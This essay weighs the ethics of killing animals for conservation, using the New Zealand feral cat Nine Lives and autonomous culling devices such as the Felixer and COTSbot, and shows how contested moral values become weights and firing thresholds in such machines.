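# Encoding contested value tradeoffs in autonomous systems: the case of killing animals for conservation

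## What do conservationists disagree about when animals are killed to protect ecosystems?

Some conservationists practise *lethal control*, which means killing animals from one population to protect another population, a species or an ecosystem. They poison rats on seabird islands, shoot goats and deer that strip hillsides bare, and trap cats and stoats that eat birds with little defence against them. Government agencies in many countries use lethal control. Other conservationists think most or all of it is wrong because the animals killed are *sentient*, meaning they can have feelings such as pain or pleasure. The disagreement is decades old and unresolved. It has recently become a problem for engineers too, because some machines now find and kill animals by themselves, and whoever builds one has to decide which animals it should kill and for what purpose.

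### The cat called Nine Lives

In 2023 the conservation project Pest Free Purerua released 20 captive-raised pāteke, or brown teal, on the Purerua Peninsula in northern New Zealand. These small nocturnal ducks once numbered in the hundreds of thousands. Their population had fallen to about 700 by the 1990s and is now about 2,000. The project's staff believed they had the local feral cats largely under control, but the first duck died within a week.

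Cameras kept recording the same large grey tabby, which the trappers named Nine Lives after repeatedly failing to catch it. The team released 20 more ducks in 2024 and lost many of those too. In July 2026 the cat came to one spot three nights in a row. The team baited cages with salmon, fried chicken and rabbit, caught it, and shot it on July 30. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Notorious Feral Cat That Feasted on Rare New Zealand Ducks Captured*, the team suspects the cat of killing as many as three-quarters of the ducks they had released. That would be about 30 ducks, or 1.5 percent of the species. This is unproven, since the team caught other feral cats in the same period, and examining this cat's stomach can show only its last meals.

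After the shooting, Yogev Israeli (2026) reported in *The End of "Nine Lives"*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that some people were glad the cat had been captured while others objected to the way it died. Their objections are described only in a weak source, *Nine Lives, the Legendary Feral Cat That Feasted on Endangered Birds* (2026), from the curiosities website Oddity Central. It quotes anonymous social media users, one of whom asked why anyone had to kill a cat that was "already safe in its cage", and another why it could not have lived out its life in a zoo.

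Anonymous posts are poor evidence of public opinion, but the question is a good one. Once the cat was caged, it could no longer threaten the ducks, so shooting it needs another reason. Keeping it would cost money, it might escape, and a wild adult cat might be miserable in an enclosure. In a television piece from before the capture, reproduced in GoTranscript's *NZ Targets Feral Cats by 2050 as "Nine Lives" Evades Traps*, the reporter says that the SPCA, New Zealand's animal welfare charity, does not think adult feral cats can really become pets. Another reason may be that the cat's life did not matter enough to justify the trouble of keeping it. This is a moral position, and people accept or reject it for reasons that extend well beyond this case.

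New Zealand's government holds a similar view. In November 2025 the conservation minister, Tama Potaka, added feral cats to the targets of Predator Free 2050, a national programme to eradicate selected introduced predators by that year. The television report gives official estimates of 2.5 to 8 million feral cats in the country. The Department of Conservation's *What you need to know now feral cats are on the Predator Free 2050 list* (2025) cites support from a public consultation, in which over 90 percent of 3,398 submissions asked for feral cats to go on the list "and/or" for better management of cats overall. Because that figure combines two requests, it doesn't show how many people asked for the killing, and people who write to consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

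Other groups object to different things. In *Predator Free 2050 Strategy adds feral cats* (2026), the charity SPCA New Zealand supports the goal of protecting native wildlife but objects to the methods. It asks for money to develop more humane ways of killing and for subsidies to neuter pet and stray cats. Network for Animals, an international campaign group, calls mass killing on this scale "indefensible", and better traps would not satisfy it. The charity Save the Kiwi answers bluntly that "we cannot please everyone or keep all cats alive" in *Why the feral cat conversation is impossible to ignore*.

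### Putting species first

*Traditional conservation* is the view that protecting species and ecosystems often justifies killing individual animals. Its best-known philosophical source is the land ethic of Aldo Leopold, an American forester and game manager. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), Leopold proposed that an act is right when it "tends to preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it tends otherwise. The biotic community is everything that lives in a place, together with its soil and water. Philosophers call an ethic like this *holistic* because the community matters first, and an individual deer or cat matters according to its effect on the community.

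In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), the philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued from the land ethic that people who defend animals and people who defend the land are not natural allies. He held that each deer is less precious the more deer there are, and that hunting them can be a duty where they are ruining their own habitat. He also held that pain and death are not evils from the standpoint of ecology, because no ecosystem works without them. If he was right, Nine Lives is an easy case, because it sets one member of a species with millions of members in the country against a duck with a population of 2,000. Callicott moderated this view in essays from the late 1980s onward, accepting that people belong to several communities at once and have duties to family, other humans and domestic animals that the land ethic does not cancel.

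Working conservationists are more likely to have taken their holism from biology. Michael Soulé's *What Is Conservation Biology?* (1985), one of the field's founding papers, lists four postulates about value: the diversity of organisms is good, ecological complexity is good, evolution is good, and the diversity of life has intrinsic value, apart from any use. Soulé presented these as value statements, separate from the field's factual claims. They imply that the untimely extinction of a species is bad, but they imply nothing about the death of one animal. Soulé regarded conservation and animal welfare as distinct concerns, though he did not think one cancelled the other. *Consequences Matter* (Johnson, Adams and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as writing that the duty to preserve species "does not in any way detract" from ethical systems that guide people's treatment of animals.

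Johnson and his 30 co-authors, all conservation scientists, give a good picture of what traditional conservation has since become. They accept that wild vertebrates are sentient and deserve moral concern, and they think lethal control is often right if it meets certain conditions. It must have a clear objective and a realistic prospect of reaching it. Being non-native or a "pest" is never enough by itself to justify killing an animal, and a target number of dead animals is no justification unless somebody can connect the number to a benefit. The people who kill should also be working on whatever human activity caused the problem.

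### Rights and compassion

The philosopher Tom Regan denied that any such conditions could justify killing. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that some animals are "subjects of a life", meaning that they perceive, remember, want things, and have lives that go well or badly for them regardless of their usefulness to others. All such animals have equal inherent value, and nobody may kill one to benefit others, however many would benefit. He called an ethic that would sacrifice individuals for the good of the biotic community "environmental fascism". He thought rarity made no difference to an animal's rights, so the last pāteke would have the same rights as a town pigeon. He was surest about mammals more than a year old, which include adult cats but not ducks such as the pāteke, though he later included birds.

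A cat cannot understand a duty, so on Regan's account it does not violate a duck's rights by hunting it, and wildlife managers should mostly let animals be. He hoped that if people respected the rights of every individual in a biotic community, the community would be preserved too. That is a plausible answer to whaling, but it looks hopeless on a peninsula where people have already released cats among birds that cannot cope with them.

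Regan wrote from outside conservation. *Compassionate conservation* is a movement within it. Its supporters hold that individual wild animals matter in themselves and that killing them for conservation is rarely or never justified. Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues gave the fullest statement in *Summoning Compassion to Address the Challenges of Conservation* (2018), which rests on four principles:

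- First, do no harm. Conservationists should begin from a presumption against hurting animals, as doctors do with patients.
- Individuals matter, and not only as members of a population.
- Inclusivity. Concern extends to every sentient wild animal, whether it is native or introduced, rare or common.
- Peaceful coexistence. Where people and wildlife are in conflict, people should look first at changing their own behaviour.

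The principles draw on virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that asks what a person of good character would do. On this view, a compassionate person does not shoot animals for the sake of a population count. Johnson and colleagues see a danger in this, and quote Alasdair MacIntyre, a modern authority on the virtues, who held that a virtue brings its inner rewards only when people exercise it "without regard to consequences". If so, a conservationist could be perfectly virtuous while species died out. But they also cite Ronald Sandler, an environmental philosopher, for the point that the most prominent virtue theories tie right action to the goods and values in the world. A compassionate conservationist who follows Sandler is much less open to the charge of indifference to outcomes.

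Supporters of compassionate conservation differ on whether killing animals is rarely or never acceptable. In 2012, as Johnson and colleagues point out, Draper and Bekoff objected to harming animals for objectives that were not valuable enough, which implies that harm may be acceptable for objectives that are. Ramp and Bekoff wrote in 2015 that they did not mean individual welfare "supersedes species or ecosystem welfare". By 2019 Wallach had confirmed that she finds all killing for conservation unacceptable. Critics mostly argue against Wallach's position, and some of their objections don't apply to the earlier ones.

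In New Zealand, Emily Major comes closest to the movement's views. She studies how people there talk about possums and other "pests". In *Not Just Possums*, Major (2026) calls the protection of native species "worthwhile and incredibly important" but objects to "cruelty disguised as conservation". Her example is a hunting competition in North Canterbury in July 2026, where participants killed 441 feral cats and other animals over three days and, she writes, children played with the bodies.

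### Counting every harm

Someone can care about individual animals as much as Wallach does and still favour killing some of them, as Jordan Hampton, Bruce Warburton and Peter Sandøe argued in *Compassionate versus Consequentialist Conservation* (2019). A *consequentialist* judges actions by their results. They say compassionate conservationists focus most on intended deaths, such as the shooting of a cat. Yet people also harm wild animals unintentionally, by clearing land, moving predators around the world, or letting a herd grow until it starves. Hampton and his co-authors want to count all of these harms, since starving is no better for an animal when nobody intended it.

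Johnson and colleagues report that this kind of count can favour killing even when it includes only animal welfare. When wild herbivores have become too numerous, lethal control can plausibly leave the animals better off overall than doing nothing.

For Nine Lives, this count weighs the death of one cat against the deaths of perhaps ten ducks a year, plus the kiwi chicks and geckos that the team thinks it was also eating. A full count also has to include prey that nobody was trying to save. Israeli lists stoats among the cat's victims, and stoats kill ducks. If he is right, some of the cat's kills may have spared pāteke, and removing it could lead to a few pāteke deaths. The count probably still favours removal, though by a smaller margin than the ducks alone would suggest. Caging the cat would also stop it from killing ducks, so the case for removing it is not necessarily a case for killing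 it.

Consequentialists disagree about which outcomes count. Utilitarians count only welfare. Johnson and colleagues use a looser form of consequentialism, in which the survival of a species also counts and can be weighed against suffering. They acknowledge the obvious objection that a large enough benefit would then excuse any cruelty, and reply that in practice there are constraints, "not least in law". This reply is weak, because the law comes from outside the theory and protects feral cats much less than people.

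### The objections, and the answer from personhood

Critics of compassionate conservation published a series of papers in 2019 and 2020. Wallach and a larger group of co-authors replied in *Recognizing Animal Personhood in Compassionate Conservation* (2020). They broke the critics' arguments into premises and found that the arguments depended on human exceptionalism, the view that humans have a moral status separate from and higher than that of every other species. They hold instead that every sentient being is a person in the ethical sense, someone whom others owe respect and may not treat merely as a means to an end.

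Alex Callen and colleagues argued in *Envisioning the Future with "Compassionate Conservation"* (2020) that conservation exists to protect biodiversity, and that the four principles, taken literally, would stop much of the work that protects it, including control of introduced species, captive breeding, fencing, moving animals to new sites, and contraception. Defenders of animal personhood reply that a purpose does not justify every means. Humans threaten far more species than cats do, yet no conservationist proposes culling humans. Protecting biodiversity therefore justifies killing cats only if cats are the sort of being one may kill for that purpose. The logic is right, but the objection is weaker than it sounds because plenty of traditional conservationists would readily accept that premise. Personhood also seems to leave more room for fences and contraception than Callen's group allowed,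 since states quarantine and relocate humans for the sake of others without denying that they are persons. But each such case still needs its own argument, which the principle "first, do no harm" does not provide.

Another objection is that conservation is already compassionate. Johnson and colleagues point to twenty years of growth in welfare science and borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two scientists experiment on animals, and one ignores their pain while the other does everything possible to reduce it. Only the first treats the animals *merely* as a means, and conservationists who kill carefully resemble the second. Wallach's group can accept that these conservationists take care but deny that this makes the killing compassionate, since nobody would call it compassionate to kill a healthy human painlessly for a third party's benefit. Parfit's example shows that careful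 conservationists don't treat animals merely as a means, but not that the killing is permissible.

In *Deconstructing Compassionate Conservation* (2019), Matt Hayward and colleagues accused the compassionate conservation movement of choosing its examples from large, charismatic mammals. Using sentience as the test of personhood answers this criticism in principle, since ducks are sentient as well as cats. It also creates a difficulty for the movement, because a cat and the duck it hunts are then both persons.

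The most important objection to refusing to kill is that it leaves more animals to suffer. Hayward's group argued this, as did Don Driscoll and Maggie Watson in *Science Denialism and Compassionate Conservation* (2019). Johnson and colleagues report that mice people brought to Gough Island in the South Atlantic eat nearly two million seabird chicks a year, with every sign of severe suffering, and are pushing some species towards extinction. In Australia, thousands of feral horses starved where authorities did not cull them. Poisonous cane toads kill native predators that try to eat them. Methods meant to replace killing can also increase it. When farmers in one study protected livestock with guard dogs instead of killing predators, the dogs and farmers together killed more animals of some predator species than before.

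Wallach's group can reply by appealing to personhood, as most people do when the lives at stake are human. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, although five deaths are worse than one, because the one is not there for the others' use. Likewise, a mouse on Gough Island is not there for the chicks' use. The reply is consistent, but the chicks are persons too, and the theory offers no way to help them when nobody can find one that avoids killing. Johnson and colleagues write that the 2018 version "has little to offer" when non-lethal options are not feasible and the need is pressing. That seems fair for the cases as described. However, the critics' calculations are less certain than the critics imply, because they depend on the killing achieving its purpose. A large poisoning operation on Gough in 2021, for example, failed to eradicate the mice.

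Critics also say that conservation should put compassion for people first, including the herder whose cattle a lion kills and the villager it might kill. Wallach's group treats this as the plainest form of human exceptionalism. I agree that it is, but many readers won't consider that a serious fault. The charge of "denialism" in Driscoll and Watson's title applies to anyone who disputes the evidence on what introduced predators do, but not to someone who accepts all the figures and still refuses to kill.

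### Where the sides part

If every pāteke became infertile tomorrow but lived a long, comfortable life, the species would be gone in about twenty years and no duck would have suffered. Soulé's postulates imply that something bad would have happened. On Regan's theory nobody would have been wronged, and a utilitarian would think the loss bad only if it made other creatures worse off. The dispute over whether species have value beyond their members is about cases like this. Compassionate conservationists do not all agree with Regan. According to Johnson and colleagues, Wallach and colleagues count extinction among the greatest challenges humanity faces, and they can value a species while still refusing to kill a cat to save it.

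The sides also differ on whether killing is worse than letting die. "First, do no harm" makes sense only if killing is worse, and consequentialists such as Hampton think that it makes no difference to the animals. The distinction is hard to apply in conservation because people have usually helped cause the deaths that they would be "letting" happen. Sailors took the mice to Gough. Pest Free Purerua bred ducks in captivity and released them where a cat was hunting. After losing most of them, it released 20 more there in 2024. Someone who takes the principle seriously might consider the second release harmful and object to it as strongly as to the shot.

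Another question is whether people owe an animal something different because it was introduced. The stated positions are closer than one would expect. Wallach's principle of inclusivity makes origin irrelevant, and Johnson and colleagues also refuse to kill an animal for its origin alone, though they treat "introduced" as a rough guide to the damage it is likely to do. One could even argue that people owe introduced animals more, because people put them in this position.

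New Zealand's actual policy draws a different distinction, between feral cats and pets, although both belong to the same species and are equally sentient. Major complains that this distinction "means the difference between life and death", and notes that the organiser of the North Canterbury hunt has a pet cat. Save the Kiwi, from the opposite camp, asks whether a cat on a trail camera is feral or somebody's pet, and then asks, "would a native species care?" It plainly would not. The two cats differ in their relationship to people, which is perhaps a good enough reason to treat them differently. Callicott's later view, which includes duties to domestic animals, could support treating them differently, but that reason concerns human attachments and could not be derived from counting ducks.

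Some participants in the debate, which Simon Coghlan and Adam Cardilini reviewed in 2022, deny that the sides differ much in practice. But the sides do seem to differ on whether to kill a healthy cat in a cage.

### Disagreement, doubt and objectives

*Moral disagreement* is a conflict between people who hold different moral views, such as Major and Andy Mentor, the manager of the Purerua project, each of whom may be quite sure of being right. *Moral uncertainty* is one decision-maker's doubt about which moral view is correct. For example, a trapper with a cat in her rifle scope might lean towards traditional conservation but have read Regan and be unable to dismiss him. Philosophers would describe her state with *credences*, degrees of belief from 0 to 1, such as 0.7 that the shot is right and 0.3 that it is a serious wrong. Her moral uncertainty is different from doubt about the facts,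 such as whether this is the cat that killed the ducks. Better cameras could resolve that factual doubt and still leave her unsure whether to fire.

The two conditions call for different remedies, which are easy to confuse. The trapper might reasonably let her credences guide her, and decide not to kill because a 30 percent chance of a serious wrong is too much. But if she then told Major that her own weighing had settled the matter, Major could fairly ask why her credences should bind anyone else. A vote can give a divided community a decision that people will live with, but a losing voter has no reason to think that the majority has discovered the moral truth. The conditions do affect each other, because finding that thoughtful people disagree with you is some reason to be less sure, though how much less is contested.

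The designer of a machine that kills animals may be in doubt, and the *stakeholders*, the people and groups with an interest in the decision whether or not they have a say in it, certainly disagree. Somebody still has to give the machine an *objective*, which is what it is built or told to achieve, including the limits on how it may do so. Suppose a system runs the traps on the peninsula and has Nine Lives in a cage. If its objective is to reduce the number of living feral cats, it kills the cat. If its objective is to have as many pāteke as possible alive in five years, keeping the cat caged works as well as killing it, so the choice depends on what the designer specified about cost. If either objective includes the limit that the system may not kill an animal it has already contained, the cat lives.

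Objectives often contain *weights*, numbers that say how much one value counts against another. A very simple one would score each plan as

score = D − w × K

where D is the number of pāteke alive at the end, K is the number of animals the system kills, and w is the weight on each of those deaths, measured in ducks. Suppose that the cat, left free, would eat ten ducks in the coming year that would otherwise live to the end of it, and that nobody can catch it alive. Shooting it then raises the score whenever w is below 10. If it is already in the cage, shooting it saves no further ducks and lowers the score for any w above zero. Regan's view does not fit the formula at all. He would want a limit, "never kill", and no finite value of w is the same as that.

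The formula also leaves out pain, the gecko, and whether the cat is somebody's pet, which has the same effect as giving each a weight of zero. An engineer who has never heard of Callicott or Wallach, and who leaves out K because the client asked for ducks, has built a machine that gives no weight to a cat's death.

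## Which machines already kill animals, and where do value judgements enter them?

The real machine most like the imaginary trap system at Purerua is the Felixer, which is used against feral cats in Australia. Once rangers set it beside a track or fence, it detects, identifies and poisons cats with nobody present. It has been on the market for about ten years. A robot called COTSbot can do much the same to coral-eating starfish, but it has barely got beyond testing.

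### How the Felixer kills a cat

The Felixer is a solar-powered box that the operator points across a narrow passage, preferably less than four metres wide, where a cat will walk past side-on. Laser sensors measure the distance to whatever crosses in front of them, and software uses these readings to check the object's size, speed and angle of movement. The anthropologist Mardi Reardon-Smith (2025) writes in *The bush turkey among the cats* that the early models detected a "cat-like shape" moving in a "cat-like way". Newer models combine the lasers with a camera and a program trained to recognise cats in images.

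If the animal passes the check, a spring squirts gel at its flank. The gel contains 8 milligrams of the poison 1080, according to Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*, an Australian guidance page. Cats groom compulsively, so the cat licks off the gel and usually dies within hours. The device then resets itself. If the animal fails the check, the device doesn't fire. The camera photographs everything that walks past, so the operator can count the mistakes afterwards.

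Tolerance to the poison, 1080, also protects some of the animals that the sensors misidentify. 1080 comes from native Australian plants, and Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Target specificity of the felixer grooming 'trap'* that wildlife that evolved alongside those plants tolerates it better than cats and foxes do. Chambers (2023) estimated that a woylie, a small endangered marsupial, would have to swallow about 19 doses in a day to die. Dogs and pet cats lack this tolerance, but their owners can fit them with Bluetooth tags that switch the device off.

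### In the desert and out of it

The best-known trial took place in early 2018. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports that the team placed 20 Felixers in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock with about 50 cats in the South Australian desert. A neighbouring paddock with cats but no Felixers served as a control. Before the trial, the team set two targets for the devices, which were to fire at more than 60 percent of the cats that passed them and at fewer than 5 percent of everything else.

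Over 41 days, the devices fired at 33 of 43 passing cats (77 percent) and at none of the 1,024 other things that went by. The estimated number of cats fell from 48 to 17, while activity in the other paddock hardly changed. A professional shooter then killed the 19 cats that were actually left.

The figure of 1,024 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it includes 201 vehicles, 30 people and 246 passers-by that nobody could identify. Another 358 were birds, and two of the devices recorded most of those because the same few species repeatedly stood in front of them. Only one bilby, a threatened marsupial, walked past in six weeks. The 165 passes by burrowing bettongs, which are about the size of a rabbit, are better evidence, but even with no errors in 165 passes, the true error rate could be nearly 2 percent. The trial showed that the device could clear most of the cats from a fenced desert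 paddock without shooting at its bettongs, but the paddock had no native animals built like a cat, so the trial couldn't show whether the device would shoot at one.

Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, ran Felixers in a non-lethal mode at nine field sites in Tasmania, one in New South Wales, and two wildlife sanctuaries to see what the device would have shot. It would have shot at Tasmanian devils on 23 percent of their 528 passes, and at wombats on 12 percent, though only 25 wombats came by. It would rarely have shot at quolls, which are spotted native carnivores. It targeted spotted-tailed quolls on about one of 507 passes and eastern quolls on none of 154. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the device could not reliably tell a devil from a target, and asked for the planned AI camera to be tested on devils before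 anyone relied on it.

John Read, who co-wrote both studies, founded the company that makes the Felixer. He and Moseby declared shares in the company in a later paper. Their financial interest is a reason to want results from other people, but Read also co-wrote the devil study, which reports the worst published result for the Felixer.

When rangers took the early models to wetter places, such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of north Queensland, the devices fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs, Reardon-Smith reports. The makers responded by adding the AI camera, which a conservation charity, the Australian Wildlife Conservancy (AWC), helped to develop. AWC says the camera cuts wrong identifications to "almost zero", but the program has to learn the local species first. One parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the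 algorithm". Before loading the poison, rangers run a Felixer in camera-only mode, usually for several months, until it stops mistaking other animals for cats.

A Felixer also needs more human labour than the word "autonomous" suggests. Reardon-Smith watched a rainforest ranger levelling the ground with a shovel. The ranger had also fitted a bigger solar panel and built an aluminium stand, and he put artificial grass under the box to keep mud off the sensors. But once the ranger has approved the classifier, the Felixer fires poison at cats without a person approving each shot.

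### Starfish robots and robotic rabbits

The developers of COTSbot approached autonomy more gradually. The crown-of-thorns starfish eats coral, and outbreaks can strip a reef. Divers used to have to inject each starfish ten or more times to kill it. In 2014 researchers introduced bile salts, which kill with one injection, making a robot practical. Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built COTSbot the next year. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* describes it as an untethered robot, 1.35 metres long, that steers itself around a reef, recognises starfish with an onboard camera and injects them.

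In its early trials the robot stayed connected to a boat. According to *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*, in the magazine Cosmos, researchers looked through its cameras, checked every starfish it identified and approved each injection in advance. Once they were satisfied with its identifications, they let it inject without prior approval and only monitored it. Digital Trends reports that if the robot can't identify a target with confidence, it can send a picture to a person for verification. Someone must still decide how low its confidence has to be before it does so.

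QUT used money from a Google competition to develop COTSbot into RangerBot, a smaller robot that one person can launch from any boat. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* states a goal of having more than 200 units in use by 2025. As far as public records show, robots are not part of routine starfish control. The Reef Authority, which manages the Great Barrier Reef's marine park, says teams of specialist divers do its culling. In the year to June 2026, the program killed 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater, or fewer than four an hour. Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (December 2026) also says that control currently relies on divers, who find and inject starfish one at a time. Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online mention of RangerBot injecting a starfish after 2018. She works for a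 firm with a competing drone, but her finding fits the official figures.

Other machines find or attract animals and leave the killing to people. In 2025 researchers and water managers in Florida put robotic rabbits in the Everglades to attract Burmese pythons, an introduced snake that has eaten most of the mammals in parts of the region. The rabbits move and give off heat. When a camera detects a python nearby, it sends an alert, and a contractor comes to remove the snake. The lure in Xinhua's report, a scent that starfish produce, would work similarly. So far researchers have filmed one wild starfish moving towards it.

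A robotic rabbit helps kill a python, but a person is still present and can decide to spare the snake. That person may not decide any better than software would, but can at least notice something the designers forgot.

In *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (2018), the philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Justin Donhauser pointed out that work on the ethics of robots had almost entirely ignored robots for environmental research, protection and repair. They asked their colleagues to distinguish the kinds of environmental robot and to study the conceptual, ethical and practical problems specific to them. The distinctions should follow the task rather than the hardware. RangerBot, for example, can survey a reef, scatter coral larvae over it or kill starfish on it, and only killing starfish requires a position on when an animal may be killed.

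### Which animal is a target?

Someone has to decide what the machine should kill, and naming a species is often the wrong way to do it. The crown-of-thorns starfish is native to the Great Barrier Reef. Xinhua's *Crown-of-thorns starfish may help coral reef diversity* (2026) reports a University of Sydney study in which living coral survived almost three-quarters of the feeding events examined. At low densities, the starfish seem to stop the dominant corals from crowding out slower-growing ones. The Reef Authority therefore aims to keep starfish at sustainable numbers rather than eliminate them. On a reef with more than 40 percent living coral, it considers the density low enough if divers cull fewer than 0.08 starfish a minute. A robot designed to give every crown-of-thorns starfish it recognises a lethal injection has a different objective from the agency it is meant to help, even if it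 never mistakes anything else for one.

The Felixer has to distinguish feral cats from pets, a distinction on which New Zealand's policy also depends. No camera can detect the difference, so the Felixer relies on Bluetooth tags. It spares cats that wear a tag and treats all other cats as feral, including pets whose owners never heard about the tags. Operators have to notify the neighbours and put up signs, which reduces the danger to pets but also shifts part of the responsibility for their safety to their owners.

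How people treat dingoes varies with the place and the season. In areas where the law protects dingoes, *Feral Cat and Fox* tells operators not to arm a Felixer while dingoes are raising pups. Elsewhere in Australia, people lay poison for them.

### How does it die?

The best evidence on how Felixer victims die comes from *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024). The team ran up to nine devices for 30 months in the desert of New South Wales and put satellite collars on cats to track them. Six cats died. The four with usable timings stopped moving between 1.5 and 7 hours after the device fired, 3.4 hours on average. The bodies lay 230 to 700 metres away.

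A collar records movement, so it can't show exactly when a cat suffers, which could begin well after the firing or end well before the cat lies still. Feral Cat and Fox lists better animal welfare among the Felixer's advantages but gives no measurements, though the claim may well be true compared with a night in a leghold trap. 1080 appeals to the designers mainly because it spares so many native animals, which benefits bettongs rather than cats. SPCA New Zealand, which wants more humane ways of killing, would presumably have considered the cat's suffering first.

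### How many mistakes are tolerable?

The trial in South Australia allowed wrong firings on up to 5 percent of passes. Feral Cat and Fox now tells operators to run a Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks and not to arm it if its rate of wrong targeting exceeds 0.5 percent. The lower limit is ten times as strict and can rule out a setting that the higher one would allow, but facts about bettongs and cats don't determine which limit is correct.

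Older Felixers have a "conservative" setting, which requires a close match to a cat, and a "standard" setting, which accepts a looser one. In Chambers's counts from Western Australia, the devices wrongly picked out 1 of 3,597 passing native animals on the conservative setting and 20 of 1,886, or 1.1 percent, on the standard setting. Of those 20, 14 were woylies. The standard setting would easily have passed the test in South Australia, but it fails the current one.

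Either percentage weights all mistakes equally, so a koala counts for as much as a magpie. The many magpies that walk past without triggering the device also make it look safer for koalas. A separate limit for each species would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how much caution a koala deserves relative to a magpie.

### How sure must the machine be?

Suppose that hitting a target does an amount of good B, hitting any other animal does an amount of harm C, and holding fire does neither. Let p be the probability that the animal in front of the machine is a target. The expected value of firing is

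pB − (1 − p)C

and firing is better than holding fire when this is above zero. Rearranged, the rule is to fire only when

p > C / (B + C)

If C is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9. If they are equal, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so nobody needs to put an absolute value on a koala, but anyone who chooses a threshold also chooses a ratio. Some heat-sensing cameras that can switch on a trap let the user set the confidence score required for each species. If that score is an accurate probability, a user who sets it to 80 percent for cats has decided that killing the wrong animal is four times as bad as killing a cat is good.

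Often it isn't an accurate probability, because p also depends on which animals live nearby. In the Tasmanian study, the Felixer targeted 23 percent of passing devils and, according to Pedler and colleagues, 47 percent of passing cats. If equal numbers of devils and cats walk by, about 67 percent of the animals it fires at will be cats, but if ten devils pass for every cat, only 17 percent will be. Cats would have to outnumber devils by more than four to one for a firing to have a 0.9 chance of hitting a cat. The same Felixer could therefore be acceptable to use in one area and indefensible in another.

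The harm C varies just as much. At Pedler's desert site, the older models fired at 20 to 23 percent of passing cats on the conservative setting and at 40 to 43 percent on the standard one. The standard setting also fired at kangaroos more often, on 2.25 percent of their passes instead of 0.41 percent. But an average female red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of about ten cartridges to have an even chance of dying, so C was tiny. For anyone who wants the cats dead, the standard setting was clearly better there under the firing rule. The state's parks service nevertheless insisted on the conservative setting for the first two years. This was the first use of armed Felixers in New South Wales, and the service may have worried that a dead bilby would damage the project's reputation. If so, it was counting harm to the project, which the rule can include but which is separate from harm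 to the bilby.

The AI model did better on both counts, firing at 44 percent of cats and at nothing else, though over only 601 nights of use. A better classifier eases the tradeoff, but its designers still have to choose a cut-off.

Holding fire also loses less than the rule assumes if the cat will come back. In South Australia, at least three of the cats that the devices missed were dosed when they walked past again. If a spared cat has a chance q of being hit later, holding fire loses only (1 − q)B, and the threshold rises to C / ((1 − q)B + C). With C at nine times B and q at one half, it rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. COTSbot's designers could aim for no false alarms because divers could follow the robot and deal with any starfish it missed.

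So far B has been positive, but it is negative for someone who thinks that killing the cat is itself wrong and that this outweighs the good it does for the cat's prey. Both parts of the expected value are then negative, so no probability justifies firing. An engineer who codes only the short form of the rule can get the opposite result. If B is −10 and C is 9, C / (B + C) is −9, and the machine would fire at everything because every probability is greater than −9.

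The same moral view can also set both B and C. In the formula for the Purerua traps, each animal the system killed counted as a loss of w ducks, and the cat would have eaten ten. B, the value of killing the cat, is then 10 − w. If any other animal's death counts for as much as the cat's, C is w and the threshold is w/10. A designer who sets w at 9 should demand 90 percent certainty, and one who sets it at 10 or more should never let the system fire.

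Another designer might count the cat's death as equal to one duck's and the death of a rare bystander as equal to 81. Killing the cat is then worth 9 ducks, and the threshold is 81/90, which is again 0.9. The first designer gives every animal the same high weight, much as compassionate conservationists would ask, and the second puts rare species first. Their machines would behave identically in this case, but if the cat were going to eat five ducks instead of ten, the second machine's threshold would rise to 0.95 and it would still kill cats when it was that certain, while the first would stop killing them.

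## How much of the disagreement could evidence settle?

Better field data would settle the dispute over lethal control if the two sides disagreed only about which methods work. Christopher Bobier and Benjamin Allen (2022) argue in *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice* that this is roughly the case, since both sides want to minimise harm to animals and differ over how to do it. If they are right, the designer of a cat-killing machine needs advice on ecology more than on moral philosophy.

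### Does everyone permit killing?

Bobier and Allen start from the fact that wildlife managers rarely have a harmless option. Goats left alone on a small island can eat it bare, and then every animal there starves, including the goats. They argue that compassionate conservationists who rely on virtue ethics should accept killing in such cases, because a compassionate person also cares about the animals that die when she does nothing.

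Those who rely on animal rights should accept it too, because even Regan made exceptions to his rule against sacrificing individuals. Under one of them, the "miniride principle", when everyone affected faces an equal harm, it is better to override the rights of the few than those of the many. In his example, 51 miners are trapped underground, and Regan would kill one to save the other 50 rather than kill 50 to save one or do nothing and let them all die.

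But that miner would have died anyway, as would the starving goats. The mice on Gough Island, which thrive on seabird chicks, would not, and nor would Nine Lives, who was doing well on ducks. Bobier and Allen write that the principle may permit killing rodents if this prevents the deaths of "rodents and seabird nestlings", but killing the mice on Gough would save only the nestlings. On Regan's account, a hunting cat violates nobody's rights, so a manager who leaves it alone is not overriding the ducks' rights, and the principle doesn't apply.

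The argument from virtue is stronger, and at least one defender of the movement accepts much of it. Kristian Cantens (2024), in *Currents in Conservation*, allows that a perfectly compassionate person might sometimes have to kill, perhaps for the sake of biodiversity. Cantens thinks the killing would still be a wrong that calls for grief, and that compassion matters even when it doesn't change the choice. That may make a difference for a person holding a rifle, but it is hard to see how it could for a Felixer, which fires when nobody is there.

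In ten of the 11 cases they compare, Bobier and Allen find that every approach may permit the harm. The exception is a mortally wounded bird, which they think a rights theorist would leave alone and a consequentialist would kill. But people who permit a harm can still disagree about how much benefit justifies it. One person might poison an island's mice to save a single albatross, and another only to save the last fifty, so they would disagree about most islands where the benefit falls between those two.

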